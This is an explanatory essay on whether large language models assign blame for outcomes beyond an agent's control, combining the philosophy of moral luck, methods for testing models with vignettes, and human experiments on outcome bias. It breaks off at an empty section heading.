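# Do large language models blame people for what they could not control?

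## The question, the main terms and how a model's blame is measured

Philosophers often illustrate the role of luck in blame with two drivers. In one version, both maintain their cars and drive carefully, but their brakes fail without warning. One car rolls to a stop in an empty street, and the other hits a child. Neither driver could have foreseen the failure or done anything about it, and the only difference between them is that a child was crossing one of the streets.

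It is hard to say what the second driver did to deserve more blame than the first. The difficulty comes from the control principle, the idea that people are morally responsible for something only to the extent that it was under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds the corollary that two people should not be morally assessed differently if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control. Everyday judgements often conflict with this. People tend to condemn a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped just as the bullet arrived, although neither gunman controlled whether his victim tripped. If such a judgement is ever correct, there is moral luck, meaning that someone can rightly be judged morally for something that depends in significant part on factors beyond their control. Some philosophers accept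 that moral luck exists and reject or narrow the control principle.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give opinions on cases like these when a user asks who was in the wrong. Their mistakes can do harm. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* that a tool that helps to moderate an online community may treat a victim as the offender. The two main hypotheses are that models follow the control principle and rate the two drivers alike, or that they reproduce the human departures from it and rate the driver who hit the child more harshly. A model could also exaggerate the human pattern or blame nobody.

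### Cause, responsibility, blame and punishment

The second driver caused the child's injury, however careful that driver was, but responsibility requires more than causation. In the account Yu and colleagues draw from the psychology of attribution, a judgement of responsibility depends on the agent's causal role, the agent's control, and mitigating facts such as coercion or ignorance. A judgement of blame is then about whether the agent deserves moral criticism after any justifications and excuses are taken into account. Blame presupposes responsibility, and responsibility presupposes causation, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient is responsible for the loss of the leg but does not deserve blame for it.

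The same account lists five features of a case that affect these judgements: whether the agent intended the action, acted freely, knew or should have known what would follow, had the practical means to prevent it, and had a duty to prevent it. Control in the narrow sense means having the practical means to prevent the outcome. The careful drivers, though, lacked foreknowledge as well as means, so a judge who excuses them may be responding to their ignorance rather than their lack of control. In one of the study's scenarios, the agents differ in such features. A general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway, and the soldier under the platoon leader also knows. Yu and colleagues asked 32 models one question about responsibility and another about blame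 for each agent in scenarios like this.

When two people attempt murder and only one succeeds, only that person is responsible for a death, yet some philosophers hold that both are equally blameworthy. On that view, luck can change what people are responsible for without changing how much blame they deserve.

Punishment is a separate matter, because a legal system may have its own reasons for considering results. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describe the control principle as a central pillar of Western criminal law, which discourages punishing people for unlucky accidents. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that American law punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for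 at least some offences. A model's recommendation of a longer sentence for the completed crime may therefore reflect the law rather than greater blame.

Researchers therefore ask separate questions. Kneer and Christen had participants rate causal and moral responsibility one after the other, partly to make them keep the two apart. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of how emotion shifts models' judgements, put each statement about blame or punishment in its own prompt. The choice of word seems to matter more for models than for people. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described patients whose habits had contributed to their illness and who then lost a scarce treatment to someone else. Models were much less willing than people to call such a patient "at fault" for losing the treatment. When the word was "responsible", models set to reason before answering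 gave ratings close to people's. The two words were tested in different sets of scenarios and on different scales (5-point and 7-point), so the size of the shift is uncertain. The shift is still reason enough not to treat a rating of responsibility as a rating of blame.

### How training could favour either hypothesis

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing, which is called pretraining. Then they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. For most chatbots, they also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

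Pretraining could push a model towards or away from the human pattern, since the text includes many news stories and forum arguments in which people blame the unlucky, but also ethics textbooks and criminal-law doctrine that set out the control principle. The effect of training on human ratings is also unclear. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, reason that human feedback should, if anything, make models more human-like. But people may not reward a chatbot for being as harsh as they would be themselves. Hosseini and colleagues think it plausible that feedback training strengthens a preference for equal treatment by penalising answers that could look discriminatory, though they do not think this explains everything they saw. The models they tested were more "textbook" than people, giving much more weight to whether a patient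 could have known the risks.

Experiments on related biases point to different stages of training as the source. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the other's instruction data. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. An experiment by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, reported in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), seems to point to fine-tuning instead. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 strongly preferred inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while the version that had only been pretrained did neither.

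The two results are compatible, because pretraining can set a model's general profile while chat tuning adds or enlarges particular biases. Itzhak and colleagues found that one form of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) rose from 0 to 0.53 in OLMo after fine-tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither experiment tested blame for bad luck, and neither did *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026). But most of the models in that study treated independent causes as independent, while the human participants did not, which suggests that training on human text doesn't always reproduce human errors.

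### How researchers run a vignette study on a model

Psychologists mostly study blame with vignettes, which are short written scenarios. They vary one or a few features of a scenario and ask everyone the same questions. The method can be used on models with little change. Almeida and colleagues repeated eight published studies on four models, including GPT-4. They used a system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model that it reacts to vignettes on psychological scales and should return only a number. They then gave it the vignette and questions in the wording used with people. They collected 100 responses per study from each model (200 in one case). Where human participants had answered several questions in sequence, the researchers also showed the model its own earlier answers, then cleared them before starting the next of these responses. Finally,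 they compared the averages in each condition with the human baseline, the answers people had given to the same material.

Repeated sampling works because a model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At the default temperature of 1, GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer every time, so Almeida and colleagues raised it to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. Hosseini and colleagues treat each new session as one participant and run ten sessions per condition.

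Answers from a hundred sessions with a model can vary much less than answers from a hundred people. In one of the eight studies, a company chairman approves a programme that will harm the environment, and participants rate his blame from 0 to 6. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.32, while the models' standard deviations averaged 0.30. A one-point gap between two conditions would therefore be about three quarters of the human standard deviation but more than three times the models'. As a result, a standardised effect size can make a model look far more swayed than people even when the gap in scale points is identical.

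The wording of a prompt can also affect the results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models' answers highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Models also sometimes decline to answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* handled refusals with a standard follow-up that asked the model to choose one of the options, whereas Almeida and colleagues discarded responses that contained no valid rating. Discarding responses does no harm if the missing ratings are random, but it would distort the average if a model mainly declined to rate the careful driver who hit the child.

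None of this shows whether a model has attitudes, and Almeida and colleagues take no position on that. "The model blames the driver" can be shorthand for "the model gave the kind of output that a person who blamed the driver would give."

### Two measures and four imaginary judges

The outcome effect is the difference in blame between two agents who acted alike with the same knowledge but whose acts had different outcomes. For the drivers, it is the blame rating of the driver who hit the child minus the rating of the driver who hit nobody. Blame without control is any blame given to an agent who, in the scenario, could not have prevented the outcome or acted otherwise. On a 7-point scale where 1 means no blame, it is the agent's rating minus 1.

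The outcome effect tests the corollary about pairs, and blame without control tests the principle itself. A judge can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, someone who gives both careful drivers a 4 has an outcome effect of zero but three points of blame without control. A judge can also fail the first test and pass the second when both drivers are at fault. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's brake-failure case, both drivers forgot to have their brakes checked. Each had some control and so deserves some blame, but giving a higher blame rating to the one who met a child is still an outcome effect.

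The table shows ratings from four imaginary judges for the careful drivers and for a third driver, who has working brakes and sees the child in time but chooses not to stop. All the numbers are invented.

| Judge | Brakes fail, nobody hurt | Brakes fail, child hit | Outcome effect | Blame without control (child hit) | Brakes work, child hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the control principle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
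| Typical human | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Exaggerates the human pattern | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Blames nobody | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The judge who follows the principle and the judge who blames nobody both score zero on both measures in the two brake-failure cases, so those cases cannot distinguish them. The third case can, because the injury is the same but the driver could have prevented it. The rating from the judge who follows the principle rises by 5.5 points, while the other judge's rating does not change. A study that contains only blameless agents therefore cannot distinguish a model that attends to control from one that has learned to avoid harsh verdicts. Verdicts that no one was at fault may also be unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), they flipped 54% of the time when the researchers altered the material.

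The exaggerating judge is included because models often exaggerate human effects in other tasks. Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to enlarge effects present in people, and in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o showed a stronger bias than human participants when inferring competence from faces. Such a judge's answers would go in the same direction as people's and correlate well with them across a set of stories, but would be further from the control principle.

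An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. The human average of 2.5 could come from a group in which nearly everyone answers 2 or 3, or from one in which a quarter answer 7 and the rest answer 1. In the second group, most people follow the control principle exactly. A model that answers 2 or 3 in every session would match that group's average without matching the answer of anyone in it.

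### The age of the models

Much of the published work used three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 from 2022, GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and by 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the release tracker endoflife.date. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. No comparable models were available for the early studies to test. Exact replication also gets harder with time, because programmers can no longer send requests through the standard interface to a model that OpenAI lists as "shutdown". Results on the three older models therefore describe only past systems, unless someone has repeated them on later ones.

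## Whether the control principle is the right standard

Whether a model is wrong to blame the unlucky depends on whether the control principle is true. Philosophers have argued about that since 1976, when Bernard Williams published "Moral Luck" and Thomas Nagel replied. If moral luck exists, a person who blames the unlucky driver more than the lucky one may be judging correctly, and a model that judges the same way has not copied an error.

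### The argument that it is a mistake

The best test is the pair of negligent drivers who forgot to have their brakes checked. The argument for treating them alike has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Two people deserve different amounts of blame only if they differ in something that was under their control.
2. The drivers differ only in whether a child was in the road, and neither of them controlled that.
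3. So they deserve the same amount of blame.
4. Someone who reacts more harshly to the driver who hit the child is claiming that this driver deserves more blame.
5. So that person has made a mistake.

Ordinary excuses support the first premise, the corollary of the control principle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck, a woman steps on your toes, and you stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her. The philosopher David Enoch compares moral assessment with assessments of rationality. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, we judge how sensible the choice was from the odds at the time, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch argues that we can assess the morality of a choice in the same way. He also thinks we have reason to want such assessments, because how well someone chose predicts their future conduct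 better than how things turned out.

An opponent can argue that luck does affect what people deserve, doubt that the drivers differ only in luck, or deny that the harsher reaction is a judgement of blame.

### Nagel's four kinds of luck

In *Moral Luck* (1979), the revised version of his reply, Nagel argues that applying the control principle consistently would leave almost nothing to blame people for, because luck affects much more than outcomes. This problem is easy to miss when the corollary only tells us to ignore whether a child was in the road when we judge a driver.

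Luck in outcomes separates the two negligent drivers. Luck in circumstances determines which moral tests a person faces. In Nagel's example, an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and someone living quietly in Argentina might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Luck in character covers temperament. An envious man cannot simply stop feeling envy, but people condemn him for it even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and does nothing to spoil their success. Luck in causal history is the old problem of free will, because earlier events outside a person's control may have determined the choice itself.

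If we set outcomes aside, we can still blame people for what they tried to do. But circumstances affect what people try to do, character affects what they would have tried in other circumstances, and earlier causes may lie behind all of it. Nagel writes that the area of legitimate moral judgement seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

Nagel does not take this result as a refutation of the principle, because he does not think the principle is a generalisation from easy cases that harder ones could overturn. He argues that when we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, we are persuaded that the lack of control matters there too. He believes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

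Michael Moore and Robert Hartman argue in the opposite direction, starting from the fact that we do blame people. We therefore already accept luck in circumstances and character, and they see no principled reason to make an exception for outcomes. Hartman imagines three would-be murderers with the same plan. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, another fires but hits a bird that flies into the bullet's path, and the third kills the target. Hartman holds that the one who sneezed is less to blame than the one who hit the bird, although only luck separates them. By analogy, the one who hit the bird is less to blame than the killer. The first judgement is the weak point, since it is easy to think that the one who sneezed is just as bad as the one who hit the bird. People have firmer intuitions about Nagel's camp officer and the man in Argentina, but those two are much less alike than two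 gunmen who both fired.

Michael Zimmerman keeps the principle and accepts most of what follows from it. Suppose George shoots Henry over an insult. Georg would freely have shot Henrik over a similar insult, but he is deaf and never heard it. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing in particular that Georg is to blame for. Everyone would then be blameworthy, or praiseworthy, because of countless things they would have done in situations they never faced. No vignette includes that information, so nobody could use this version of the principle to score a model.

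Michael Otsuka instead proposes a narrower principle, that people are blameworthy only if they had the kind of control that would have allowed them to be entirely blameless. Under this principle, if someone takes a risk they should not have taken, the resulting harm can increase their blame. Nagel similarly writes that in everyday judgements of negligence, overall blame seems to correspond to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a negligent driver has a fault of 2, and that the outcome has a seriousness of 1 if the street is empty and 5 if a child dies. The driver's blame is then 2 or 10. A careful driver has a fault of 0, so the blame is 0 either way. A judge who follows this rule shows a large outcome effect for negligent drivers and none for careful ones.

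Supporters of the unqualified principle reply that the death adds to what the negligent driver is responsible for, but not to how much the driver is to blame. Matt Talbert gives a further argument for separating the two. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim, and either shot alone would have killed him. Philosophers disagree about how much each assassin contributed to the death, because they hold different theories of causation. It seems odd that we would have to settle that dispute before saying how bad each assassin is. Talbert argues that if the size of the contribution does not matter to blame, then neither does the outcome.

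### Outcomes as evidence of fault

Outside thought experiments, we rarely know that two drivers were equally negligent. The one who hit a child may have been going faster or looking the other way, and the accident is some evidence of that. Several philosophers similarly argue that people condemn murderers more than people who attempt murder and fail because success is a fallible sign of full commitment to the plan. On this view an outcome is only evidence of fault and doesn't increase it, and we would stop treating two people differently if we knew they had the same intentions and commitment. Hindsight bias could also make the unlucky driver look more negligent, because a harm can seem more foreseeable once we know it happened.

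Richards, one of these philosophers, extends the argument to luck in circumstances. He thinks we should judge people for what they would have done, and that what they did is often our strongest evidence of this. The argument seems harder to extend to luck in character or causal history.

Moore argues that the best explanation of these same reactions is that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. We resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. The appeal to evidence offers another explanation of the resentment, but it seems to explain the guilt less well, because a driver who forgot to check the brakes knows about the lapse without having an accident.

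The dispute affects how to read a vignette study. If the story leaves the drivers' care vague, a harsher rating for the driver who caused harm may reflect a reasonable inference that this driver was less careful. But if the story states that both drivers took exactly the same care, only someone who accepts moral luck can defend the difference in ratings.

### The lorry driver and agent-regret

Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as a distressing feeling about the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. The feeling includes the thought that it would have been much better to have done otherwise, and may include a wish to compensate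 the victim. Williams points out that we feel sorry for the driver but still think there is "something special about his relation to this happening", even though he was not at fault.

Agent-regret may offer another defense of the control principle. Perhaps we expect the driver who hit a child to feel more distress and do more to make amends, and mistake that expectation for a belief that this driver is more to blame. Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one is not responsible for them. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* considers how others should treat someone who has caused harm without fault, and draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond without blame.

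Darren Domsky objects that we do more than want the negligent driver who killed a child to feel worse. We also judge that driver to be more blameworthy. Moore adds that if people should blame themselves more after causing greater harm, there is no good reason left to deny moral luck.

Nagel writes that a lorry driver who is entirely without fault "will feel terrible" but will not have to reproach himself, so this driver is not an example of someone who deserves blame for bad luck. For Nagel, the case becomes one of moral luck only if the driver was at least slightly negligent. Hill (2022), in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy*, makes the same distinction with two surgeons who operate without washing their hands, one in the 1700s, before anyone knew what caused infections, and the other in 2021. Both infect patients and may feel awful, but only the modern surgeon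 is at fault. Hill argues that we therefore cannot use our sympathy for the lorry driver to decide what negligent or reckless people deserve.

In a 1993 postscript, Williams accepted that the control principle is built into morality. But he argued that morality can be immune to luck only if we stop treating it as the supreme value, and that we should care more about the wider question of how to live.

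Researchers who test models need to account for agent-regret when they word their questions. Asked "How bad should the driver feel?", a judge could reasonably give a higher rating for the careful driver who hit a child than for the one who hit nobody, even if the judge blames neither.

### Blaming someone who had no alternative

Another argument concerns only one agent. People are responsible only for what they controlled. Someone who could not have done otherwise did not control what they did, so they are not responsible and deserve no blame.

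In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) rejected the idea behind this argument, that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He called this the principle of alternate possibilities. It seems to explain why we excuse people who act under threat, so he began by asking why a threat excuses someone. Suppose Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts out of fear. In another, the threat would have been enough to move him, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt excuses the first Jones and holds the second responsible, because he thinks a threat excuses people only when it accounts for what they did.

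One could object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the story. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would hypnotise him or manipulate his brain to make him decide to do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet everything happened just as it would have without Black. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. His replacement principle excuses people who did something "only because" they could not have done otherwise.

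The most influential reply concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets it out as a dilemma. Black needs some earlier sign, such as an inclination that shows up in Jones's brain. If the sign guarantees the decision, a prior cause determined Jones's choice, and philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have chosen differently, so he had an alternative. Either way, Jones is not both clearly responsible and without an alternative.

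Derk Pereboom designed a case to escape the dilemma. Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. A device in his brain would make him claim the deduction if such a reason occurred. None does, though one could have at any moment, and Joe claims the deduction on his own. The device never acts and no sign settles his choice in advance, but he could not have chosen otherwise. Critics dispute this case as well. People's views on determinism do not fully explain the disagreement. Vihvelin thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism, but still argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change anyone's mind.

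John Martin Fischer at first thought Frankfurt had shown that responsibility does not require control. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), he argued that even someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility can accept this. In a 1998 book with Mark Ravizza, he instead distinguished two kinds of control. Regulative control means having alternatives, and so having a say in which outcome occurs. Guidance control is control over how one acts, and it does not require alternatives. People have it when the process that leads them to act responds to reasons, meaning that in at least some situations, stronger reasons to do something else would have led them to do it.

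One of their examples is a learner driver, Sally, in a car with dual controls. She steers right, as her instructor wants. If she had started to go any other way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. Sally steers the car right, though she has no control over whether it goes right.

The views come apart most clearly over one harmful act. Suppose that Black wants Jones to run over a cyclist.

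| View | Jones does it for his own reasons and Black does nothing | Black takes over and makes Jones do it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of alternate possibilities, with no alternative left to Jones | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| The dilemma reply | To blame if he could still have decided otherwise; doubtful if a prior cause fixed his decision | Not to blame |
| Frankfurt | To blame, as much as if Black had been absent | Not to blame |
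| Fischer and Ravizza | To blame, because he had guidance control | Not to blame, because he had neither kind of control |

A study that measures blame for what people could not control would count any blame of Jones as a departure from the control principle, even when he acts for his own reasons. That blame is correct on Frankfurt's view. It even fits the control principle on Fischer and Ravizza's view, if "control" means guidance control. To test for a clear error, a study therefore needs an agent who acts only because of the constraint.

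Many constraints also leave some choice open. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room, finds he likes the company and is glad to stay. He cannot leave, but he could have protested or tried the door, so we can hold him responsible for deciding to stay without holding him responsible for staying. Earlier choices matter too. A man who becomes violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from punching someone, yet he deserves blame if he chose to drink. Most defenders of the alternatives principle accept this, since he could have chosen not to drink.

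### Three standards for judging a model

A researcher can compare a model's verdict with a moral principle, with people's answers or with the model's own answers to equivalent cases. The three comparisons can give different results. For example, a model that adds two points of blame whenever someone dies is consistent, but it violates the control principle and may or may not match people's answers.

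Researchers most often evaluate a model's moral judgements by comparing them with an external answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In 52 (75%), researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' opinions. Only 28 (41%) covered consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and 10 (15%) covered whether verdicts were reasonable, with some papers counted in more than one group. All but one of the 69 evaluated verdicts, and about half also asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the verdict actually rested on the stated justification. The search ended in July 2025, so the counts leave out later work.

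Snoswell and colleagues object to treating human agreement as the right answer, mainly because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A researcher who wants a single standard has to combine their answers. Different methods of combining them give different results, and the combined view can contradict itself.

Suppose three people agree that a driver deserves extra blame for an injury if and only if the driver was at fault and harm adds to the blame of people at fault. Anna accepts both conditions, so she assigns extra blame. Ben thinks the driver was at fault but that harm adds nothing. Carla thinks harm adds to blame but that this driver was not at fault. Each condition has majority support, but Ben and Carla form a majority against the extra blame. A model trained to match the majority on every question would learn an inconsistent position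 that none of the three holds.

Snoswell and colleagues propose that a model should be reasonable rather than agree with people. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat morally similar situations alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. Schuster and Kilov (2025) raise a related problem in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. They argue that training a model on crowdsourced judgements, human feedback or a written set of principles (constitutional AI) fails to justify its answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

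Consistency is a less neutral standard than it looks, because someone has to decide which cases are morally similar. A supporter of the control principle will say that the two negligent drivers are similar and that a model should rate them alike, while Moore and Otsuka will say that the drivers differ in a way that matters. Consistency avoids this dispute only when the cases differ in a way that no view treats as morally relevant, such as how the answer options are labeled. It is also a weak standard on its own, since a model that never blames anyone would meet it.

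Agreement with people is also ambiguous, because people may not want an AI system to judge as they do. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Kneer and Viehoff that people more often favored fairness over the greatest total welfare when an AI agent, rather than a human, was allocating scarce resources.

In their own experiment, Chen and Xie asked 1,002 US adults whether it was permissible to divert a runaway mine train towards one person to stop it killing four. The share who said yes was 71.1% whether a repairman or a robot stood at the switch, but it fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Both results are about what an agent should do, so they bear only indirectly on how a model should assign blame. But they do suggest that a model could match people's own ratings exactly and still not judge as people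 would want an AI system to.

### Which departures are errors

None of these philosophical views supports blaming a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning. The driver had no control over the accident and took no culpable risk and, if the story says so plainly, we have no reason to infer a hidden fault. These views also don't support blaming someone who runs over a cyclist only because another person has taken over their brain. A model that blames either person has made an error, and a researcher can score it as one without settling the debate about moral luck. This is consistent with Snoswell and colleagues' view that extreme cases may have a right answer.

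A model is also wrong not to blame a driver who sees a child in time to stop and chooses not to. Only someone who accepts the bleakest reading of Nagel's argument, that nobody is ever to blame for anything, could defend that answer.

A researcher can measure what a model does, but has to name a theory before calling the result a mistake. Zimmerman, Enoch and Talbert would say it is an error to blame a negligent driver more because he hit a child, but Moore, Hartman and Otsuka would not. Blaming Jones when Black does nothing is an error on a strict reading of the alternatives principle, but not on Frankfurt's view. Robert Adams argues that we rightly blame people for racist attitudes even if they cannot control them, while his opponents would blame only the actions that express those attitudes or the failure to work against them.

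## How people judge agents who lack control

Philosophers who write about moral luck usually assume that ordinary people blame the unlucky driver more than the lucky one. Whether they do depends largely on whether they see one driver or both. Most psychologists showed each participant a single agent, lucky or unlucky, and compared the two groups' average judgments. But the philosophers' puzzle is about someone who considers both agents, knows that they differ only in luck, and still judges them differently.

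### One agent or two

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested the same stories both ways. In one story, a mother is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes he will, and leaves for five minutes. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son dead in the water, while in the other the mother, Beth, finds hers standing where she left him. The participants, US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rated from 1 to 7 how blameworthy the mother was for leaving her son alone and how much punishment she deserved. They also rated how wrong and how permissible leaving him was.

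In the first experiment, 196 people each read about only one mother. Those who read about Anna gave higher blame ratings than those who read about Beth, with a Cohen's d of 0.39. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on punishment was twice as large, at 0.79. Another 95 people read about both mothers and rated each of them. The effect on blame fell to 0.24, and 87% gave the two mothers exactly the same blame rating, so the effect came entirely from the other 13%.

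The pattern held when 89 other people read both stories and said how much they agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth. Again 87% agreed, and 60% of the whole group agreed completely. Only 52% agreed that the two mothers deserved the same punishment.

Kneer and Machery repeated the comparison with a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and does not test it. In one version three children die of lead poisoning, and in the other none do. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, later added stories about a strawberry farmer who spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings, and a man who tests a repaired car by speeding through a usually deserted intersection. The table gives the outcome effects as Cohen's d, and the share of people who rated the two agents identically when shown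 both versions.

| Story | Blame, one agent shown | Blame, both shown | Same blame | Punishment, one agent shown | Punishment, both shown | Same punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath (Kneer and Machery) | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Toymaker (Kneer and Machery) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 83% | 1.07 | 0.64 | 55% |
| Flood (Kneer and Skoczeń) | 0.70 | 0.49 | over 60% | 1.18 | 0.63 | 49% |
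| Intersection (Kneer and Skoczeń) | 0.52 | under 0.28 | 86% | 1.45 | 0.74 | 48% |

In all four stories, most people who saw both agents blamed them equally. The evidence that seeing both agents shrinks the average effect on blame is less consistent. The effect hardly changed for the toymaker, and Kneer and Machery give the side-by-side figure as 0.30 in one place and 0.35 in another.

Seeing both agents may help people to reflect, but it may also lead them to guess that the researchers are checking for consistency, since the two stories differ only in their endings. Still, the ratings fit people's stated general views. After rating the toymakers, 83% of the 320 participants agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy if chance alone makes one result very bad. Those who agreed more strongly tended to show a smaller gap in their blame ratings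 (a correlation of −0.28). When 121 people answered the general questions without reading any story first, about three quarters still favoured equal blame.

Every agent in the table took a risk that a careful person might have avoided. These experiments therefore cover the negligent agents that philosophers disagree about, but do not show how people treat someone who did nothing careless.

### How a bad outcome raises blame

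People who see only one agent might blame an unlucky agent more than a lucky one because they think the unlucky agent knew what would happen. Kneer and Machery tested this explanation on 566 people, each of whom read about one mother. Anna's readers were no more likely than Beth's to say that the mother knew or believed an accident was coming. But they put the probability of an accident at 58.8% on average, compared with 47.4% for Beth's readers. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was very likely, which roughly means they thought she was more negligent.

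This suggests that the death makes an accident seem more probable, which makes the mother seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Kneer and Machery tested the last of these steps in the toymaker case with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect remains when intermediate variables are held constant. With perceived probability and negligence held constant, the outcome no longer had a statistically significant effect on blame, but it still had one on punishment.

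Kneer and Skoczeń tried to eliminate hindsight bias, the first link in the chain. They published their plans in advance and ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants, five using the flood story and five repeating them with the speeding driver. In the bad version of the flood story, an unexpected downpour kills a worker and two children. Readers of this version thought the farmer had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, judged her more negligent and blamed her more. As with the toymaker, perceived risk and negligence accounted for the effect on blame, but not for about two thirds of the effect on punishment.

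They then tried three remedies. Asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they learned the ending made little difference to the outcome's effect on blame, which was 0.56 with the estimate and 0.70 without it. Describing both possible endings and then saying which one happened worked better, cutting the effect from 0.94 to 0.48 in a new set of participants. In the last version, an expert witness states that there was a 5% chance of a flood that year. The outcome then had no significant effect on perceived probability or negligence, but it still had an effect of 0.38 on blame. The effect on blame was almost the same, 0.40, in the case of the speeding driver. So hindsight bias explains much of the outcome effect on blame, but probably not all of it.

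The shift in probability may be rational. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out treating every probability of an accident from 0 to 100% as equally plausible should raise their estimate from 50% to 67% after a single accident, or lower it to 33% after a single uneventful evening. The gap between Anna's readers and Beth's was smaller, at about 11 points. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) defend a similar view in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. They argue that an outcome can make readers aware of a possibility they had not considered, and that readers can then reasonably reassess the agent's choice. On this view, seeing both endings would remove the effect because everyone would have the same information.

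Kneer and Machery reply that negligence depends on how risky the act seemed when the agent acted. Anna could not have known the outcome then, so a reader who rationally raises their estimate of the risk after learning the outcome still has no reason to think she should have known better. The reply is weaker when a story doesn't settle what the agent could have known, because the death may then be evidence of a danger that the mother could have noticed.

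### Agents who did nothing careless

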